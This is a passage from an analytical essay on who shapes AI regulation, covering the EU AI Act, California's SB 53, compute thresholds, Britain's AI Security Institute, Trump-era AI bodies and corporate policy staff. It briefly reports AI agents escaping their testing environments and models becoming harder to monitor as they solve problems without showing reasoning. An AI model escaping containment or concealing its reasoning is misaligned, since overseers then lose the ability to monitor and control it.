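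Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that advisers hired in this way might serve their organisations' funders. Buchanan replies that he followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The documents show who paid him, but not whether a donor influenced him. Buchanan is best known for helping to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic supports those restrictions, but so do many politicians in both parties who have no connection with the company.

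President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had turned its reporting requirement into a permanent regulation.

### Europe's law and its code of practice

Lawyers and economists at the European Commission drafted the EU's AI Act. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author, has a doctorate in criminal law. Lucilla Sioli, who ran the responsible directorate, is an economist and career official. A group of 52 outside experts, some of them computer scientists, advised the Commission before it published the proposal in April 2021.

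The proposal sorted AI systems by use. Software that ranks job applicants would face strict requirements, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none. A general-purpose model, which can do both tasks and many others, did not fit this scheme. EU governments and the European Parliament added rules for such models during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious.

Two engineers took part in the final talks on the EU AI Act in December 2023. Carme Artigas, who negotiated for the member governments, had trained in chemical engineering and founded a data company. Thierry Breton, the commissioner, had an engineering degree and had run a large IT firm. Parliament's negotiators were Dragoș Tudorache, a former judge, and Brando Benifei, who had studied law. None of the four was an AI researcher, although Artigas and Breton had managed people who built software.

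The Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, but it doesn't explain in detail how. The Commission therefore asked 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of a code of practice. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, as well as law professors, governance researchers and a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the final text appeared in July 2025.

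The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused. As with NIST and DNA screening, the generalists' text determines who has duties, and the specialists' text largely determines what those duties involve.

### California asks for a second opinion

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, a lawyer. Newsom, who studied political science, objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them. He then asked three people to lead an expert report: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist; Jennifer Chayes, a mathematical physicist who heads Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

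Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener changed his new bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations more closely, and Newsom signed it that September. Large developers must now publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days.

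This is unusually good evidence that experts influenced an AI law, because the bill's text changed after they reported. But Newsom had chosen the experts, including Li, who runs an AI start-up and had publicly criticised the vetoed bill. SB 53 was much milder than that bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Newsom might have signed a mild bill anyway, and the report may have served mainly to make the compromise respectable.

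### How a number of calculations became a legal definition

For all three sets of rules, the drafters had to decide which models were powerful enough to regulate. They couldn't measure danger directly, so they used the number of calculations that go into training a model.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports its training plans, security and test results to the government |
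| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risks |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | The developer publishes a safety plan |

Anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can estimate how many calculations its training took. Training takes about six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. In 2024 Meta released a version of its Llama model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. This is nearly four times the European threshold but less than half the Californian one.

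*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave 10²⁶ as an example of where a simple threshold might be set. The White House order adopted the same number three months later, though no public document shows that its drafters took it from the paper. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the best-known model, at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the American threshold probably covered no model on the market, while the European one covered GPT-4.

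A threshold of this kind appeals to lawyers for the same reason Mary Warnock preferred a limit in days for embryo research. A company can work out in advance whether it will exceed the number, and a court can check. But Reuel, Soder and colleagues point out in *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) that governments had no way to verify whether someone was training a large model, so in practice regulators depend on companies to declare it.

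The number also goes out of date, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both the European and the Californian thresholds.

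A specialist can predict this problem, and the drafters made some allowance for it. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk after a warning from its scientific panel. California's technology department must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold. The European arrangement is closer to Collingridge's advice to favour decisions that are easy to correct.

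Officials also had to settle details that the politicians had left open, such as whether a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes legally responsible for it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it generally does if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. An engineer can calculate that fraction, but no experiment could settle whether the threshold should be a third or a quarter.

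### Britain hires its own testers

Britain has concentrated on testing AI models instead of writing rules for them. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had studied engineering. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The institute could recruit researchers from leading companies partly because the government let it break the civil service's usual pay rules. Its job advertisements offered the most senior researchers £145,000 a year, with a basic salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. AI companies pay far more, but the allowance more than doubled what the government would otherwise have offered. Killen and colleagues had named low pay as one reason STEM graduates avoid public service, and the institute shows that a government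 can address it for a small group.

Specialists and generalists divide the work. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI, while the first director, Oliver Ilott, was a career official. The researchers therefore have a colleague who knows how to get decisions made in Whitehall.

There is some evidence that their tests make a difference. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had fixed some of them. OpenAI had an interest in appearing responsive, but its account is specific, and a team without technical staff could not have written those reports.

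However, ministers gave the institute no power to block a model's release or demand access to a model. It can tell a minister that a model is dangerous, but the minister then has to find a legal way to act. In December 2026 the institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. A team of generalists would have had trouble discovering this, but deciding how to respond is the kind of work they are meant to be good at.

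### Four lawyers in Washington

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) identifies the force's leader and three other members. Their official biographies show that all four have law degrees.

| Official | Government post | Training | Earlier career |
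|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Engineering, economics and law | Corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law | Senate lawyer, solicitor general of Virginia |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer at the Pentagon | Government and law | Executive at Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Public policy and law | Managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |

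A quarter of the group has a STEM degree, because Clayton studied engineering as an undergraduate. He then spent most of his career in corporate law and financial regulation, so the degree is weak evidence of what he knows about AI. Michael and Kupor have no technical degrees but have worked in or around technology companies for many years, and they may well know more about the industry. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, another lawyer, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a financier, are also to take part.

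Such a group can still call on specialists, but its members decide what to ask them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Kupor and other officials want to rely on outside auditors who report to companies' boards, because a company that misleads its investors can face serious trouble under securities law. Clayton used to run the agency that enforces that law. The plan is sensible because securities law has real penalties and experienced enforcers. But it treats AI as a problem of corporate disclosure, and disclosure works only if the auditors can tell whether a model is safe. Reuel and colleagues warned in 2024 that few organisations could do such audits and that many of the risks had no reliable tests.

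As with the hydrogen bomb, knowing what people in the administration studied would not help much in predicting their position. Curi describes one camp, including Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, that has quietly encouraged some oversight. Another, including Michael and the investor David Sacks, worries that regulation will slow development or reduce competition. None of the four is a scientist.

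The force has no budget or authority in law, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Curi reports that it will work for 120 days, so it should finish in early February 2027. Ferguson, one of its members, already has more power over AI companies than the group does. His commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation METR over AI agents that escaped from their testing environments.

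#### A decision made through export controls

The US government's strongest action against an AI model relied on export controls rather than a law about AI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order issued that month disclaims any licensing requirement.

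The Commerce Department contains both the bureau that enforces export controls, which has many lawyers and trade officials, and NIST, which has a centre for testing AI models. Specialists effectively made the decision if NIST's testers found a specific hazard in the models, but generalists did if trade officials acted on a general worry. The public cannot tell which happened, or judge whether the decision was a good one, because the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework as late as November, according to The Information.

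### The President's science council

In March 2026 Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which is made up of people from outside the federal government. According to the Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), 12 of the 13 are "executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments". The group campaigns against corporate influence in government, and the title shows its opinion of these people, so the count needs checking.

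The first part of the claim is correct if "executives" includes former ones. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists the members and their posts, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The only university scientist is John Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics who also co-founded a quantum computing company. *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology* (Zeitzer, 2026) lists the same 13 names. The part about AI investments is less certain. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, for example, run companies that develop nuclear fission and fusion power. They may profit from selling electricity to data centres, but that is a weaker interest than owning an AI company.

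According to their published biographies, nine of the 13 members have degrees in science, engineering or computing, and four have doctorates. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Huang, Sergey Brin of Google and Lisa Su of AMD as members of the National Academy of Engineering, which elects people for outstanding technical work.

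The council differs from its predecessors much more in its members' interests than in their training. Taylor reports that in Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and only two of the other seven were chief executives. The rest were mostly heads of research, who have less responsibility for a company's share price. The current members know a great deal about AI, but many of them would lose money under a strict rule, and they know that the president knows this. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that their advice will be less useful to him than advice from equally knowledgeable people with no such stake, unless he wants the same outcome as the members.

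The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) allows the council up to 24 members from industry, universities and government. Even if the president gave all 11 remaining seats to university scientists, they would be just short of a majority on a full council, so its earlier balance is unlikely to return.

### A misleading comparison of AI officers

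Chief AI officers oversee how their own federal agencies use AI, and they meet in a council. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compares 17 members of the council under Biden with nine under Trump. It reports that 89% of the Trump members had their previous job in government, compared with 19% of the Biden members. Denford, Dawson and Desouza infer that Biden's council was mainly meant to generate ideas, and that Trump's is meant to put AI to use.

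The percentages cannot support this, because Denford and colleagues classified Biden's officials by their last role before joining the council, but Trump's by their current role. Council members work for the federal government, so nearly all of them would count as government employees by their current role, whichever president they served.

The 19% is also hard to explain. No whole number out of 17 gives 19%, though three out of 16 does. The list of Biden members includes Antony Blinken, the secretary of state; Shalanda Young, the budget director; Prabhakar; and two senior technology officials, Clare Martorana and Eric Hysen. All five had held those posts since 2022 or earlier, and the council dates from 2024. By the stated rule, these five alone would make up 29% of the 17. Perhaps the researchers sometimes used the job a person held before joining the administration.

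Denford and colleagues also compare the two groups' fields, a comparison that does not depend on the percentages. They describe Biden's officials as coming from a wider mix of policy, science, health, budgeting and law, and Trump's as coming mostly from cybersecurity, data and technology management. That may well be true, and would make the newer council more technical in one sense. But nine people are too few to show a policy, and at least two of them, Helena Fu and Jonathan Mayer, had held AI posts under Biden.

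### When AI found weaknesses in encryption

A dispute in late 2026 shows what can happen when a government already has specialists in a subject. On 30 November, Anthropic published results that one of its models had found about lattices, the mathematical structures behind new encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The main result was a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain lattice problems. Banks and governments are moving to these encryption methods, so they needed to know quickly whether to stop.

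A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack almost at once. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) concluded that the attack does not break the two main US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue with the move. NIST, which wrote the standards after years of public competition among cryptographers, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

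The specialists could work this quickly because they had advantages that AI regulators lack. Cryptographers agree on what it means to break a code, and computers had checked the new proofs. NIST already had people who understood the subject when the emergency began. Nobody has a comparable definition of a safe AI model, so an equally expert panel might have argued for months about Anthropic's withdrawn models.

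People agreed less about policy than about the mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic had also told the government about unpublished weaknesses in encryption already in use. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

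The NSA employs many mathematicians, so this was not generalists panicking about something they did not understand. But the agency has mixed motives, since its job includes both protecting American codes and breaking foreign ones. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued that month against slowing the research, on the grounds that other countries might make the same discoveries. Like Acheson's reply to Oppenheimer, her objection rests on a judgement about other countries.

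### Too many technologists or too few?

Critics make two opposite complaints about AI policy. The first is that governments hand it to technologists too readily, as Mittelsteadt argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023). He found that all but four of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Mittelsteadt is a computer scientist, so his argument does not favor his own profession.

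His best example is a task force that studied whether the government should provide researchers with computing power. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They produced a 104-page report with detailed plans for running such a service, but spent only two paragraphs establishing that there was a problem to solve. Mittelsteadt thinks economists would have asked whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI, and he believes it mostly does not. His criticism of the report is fair, but his answer now looks weak, at least for the most advanced models. Denford and colleagues cite a forecast that the world will spend $2.5 trillion on AI in 2026, more than half of it on infrastructure.

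Reuel and colleagues make the other complaint, that governments lack the technical skill to carry out their own policies. They found that laws and official plans in the EU, the United States and China relied on tools that did not exist, such as reliable ways to protect personal data in language models or to detect AI-generated text. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Engineers at the aviation regulator had not fully understood a piece of flight software, so they classified it as low-risk and it received less scrutiny.

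That example supports their argument less than it first appears to. The regulator did employ engineers, but engineering degrees alone were not enough. It needed people who understood this particular software and had the time and independence to question the manufacturer.

Their figures on recruitment are also weak. They report that fewer than 1% of people with new AI doctorates in the United States go into government, but the survey dates from 2017. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well prepared governments are. And they are AI researchers calling for governments to employ more AI researchers. (Anka Reuel, the lead author, later became a vice-chair of the European code of practice.)

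Both complaints can be true, because they concern different roles. Mittelsteadt mostly counts members of advisory bodies and holders of prominent jobs, while Reuel and colleagues focus on the staff who turn a policy into requirements and check whether companies comply. A government can have famous computer scientists on its committees but still lack regulatory staff who can understand a test report. Mittelsteadt accepts that most agencies need more technical staff.

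He also groups computer scientists with technology executives, which makes it hard to tell whether governments defer to technical knowledge or to successful companies. He describes how Sunak's government became more worried about AI after meeting the heads of the leading laboratories in 2023. They may have persuaded Sunak because they understood the technology or because they controlled it. The second explanation seems to deserve more attention, since the new science council has many members with technical degrees but almost no independent scientists.

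### The companies' own policy staff

Companies employ a third group who influence the rules. These people know both the technology and the policy process, at least in part, but they represent their employers' interests. In *Investing in Political Expertise*, Hall and Sun (2026) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that companies employ about 259,000 policy workers in the United States, who monitor regulation, write position papers and advise product teams. The estimate falls to about 167,000 without those who work only on compliance. The same companies had about 13,000 lobbyists.

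These are rough estimates. Hall and Sun identified policy workers from their job titles, then had an AI model read thousands of job advertisements to estimate how often each title meant policy work. The model agreed with human readers in 96% of a sample of 500. But nobody knows how much time these workers spend on policy, and 42% of the advertisements Hall and Sun classified were for compliance work. The data also cover every industry, and most of the largest teams belong to drug companies. Meta had about 126 policy workers on average and Amazon about 77.

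Policy workers have very different careers from lobbyists. In the main analysis, fewer than 2% of policy workers had worked in government, compared with 70% of lobbyists. The figures in an appendix differ widely from these, at 4% and 49%, but in both sets lobbyists are more than ten times as likely to have government experience. Companies evidently hire lobbyists for their contacts and policy workers for other reasons. People who had held a policy job before were about 30 percentage points more likely to be in one than colleagues who had not, so many of them seem to make a career of policy work.

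Hall and Sun do not report how many policy workers have science degrees. About half have a master's degree or higher, 15% have an advanced degree in business, and 4% have one in law. Many are probably generalists by training who have learned one industry's problems very well. A company's policy manager who has followed AI rules for six years may therefore deal with a British official who took over the subject last spring. She can also ask her company's engineers how a model works, and the official may have to rely on her for that information.

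This kind of influence rarely leaves a public record, because American disclosure rules cover lobbying but not writing a briefing paper that a lobbyist later delivers. The standards that determine what AI laws require in practice are especially open to it. Reuel and colleagues note that the committees that write these standards depend heavily on contributions from the industry concerned, which matters far more for a standard on how a company proves its model is safe than for one on how two devices connect.

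Companies can also oppose politicians who know the subject. Alex Bores, a New York legislator with a master's degree in computer science, sponsored his state's law on advanced AI and ran for Congress in 2026. The Revolving Door Project reports that he narrowly lost the Democratic primary after Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's chief lobbyist had advised on, spent more than $8 million against him. He might have lost anyway, but other candidates considering AI laws will have noticed how much was spent.
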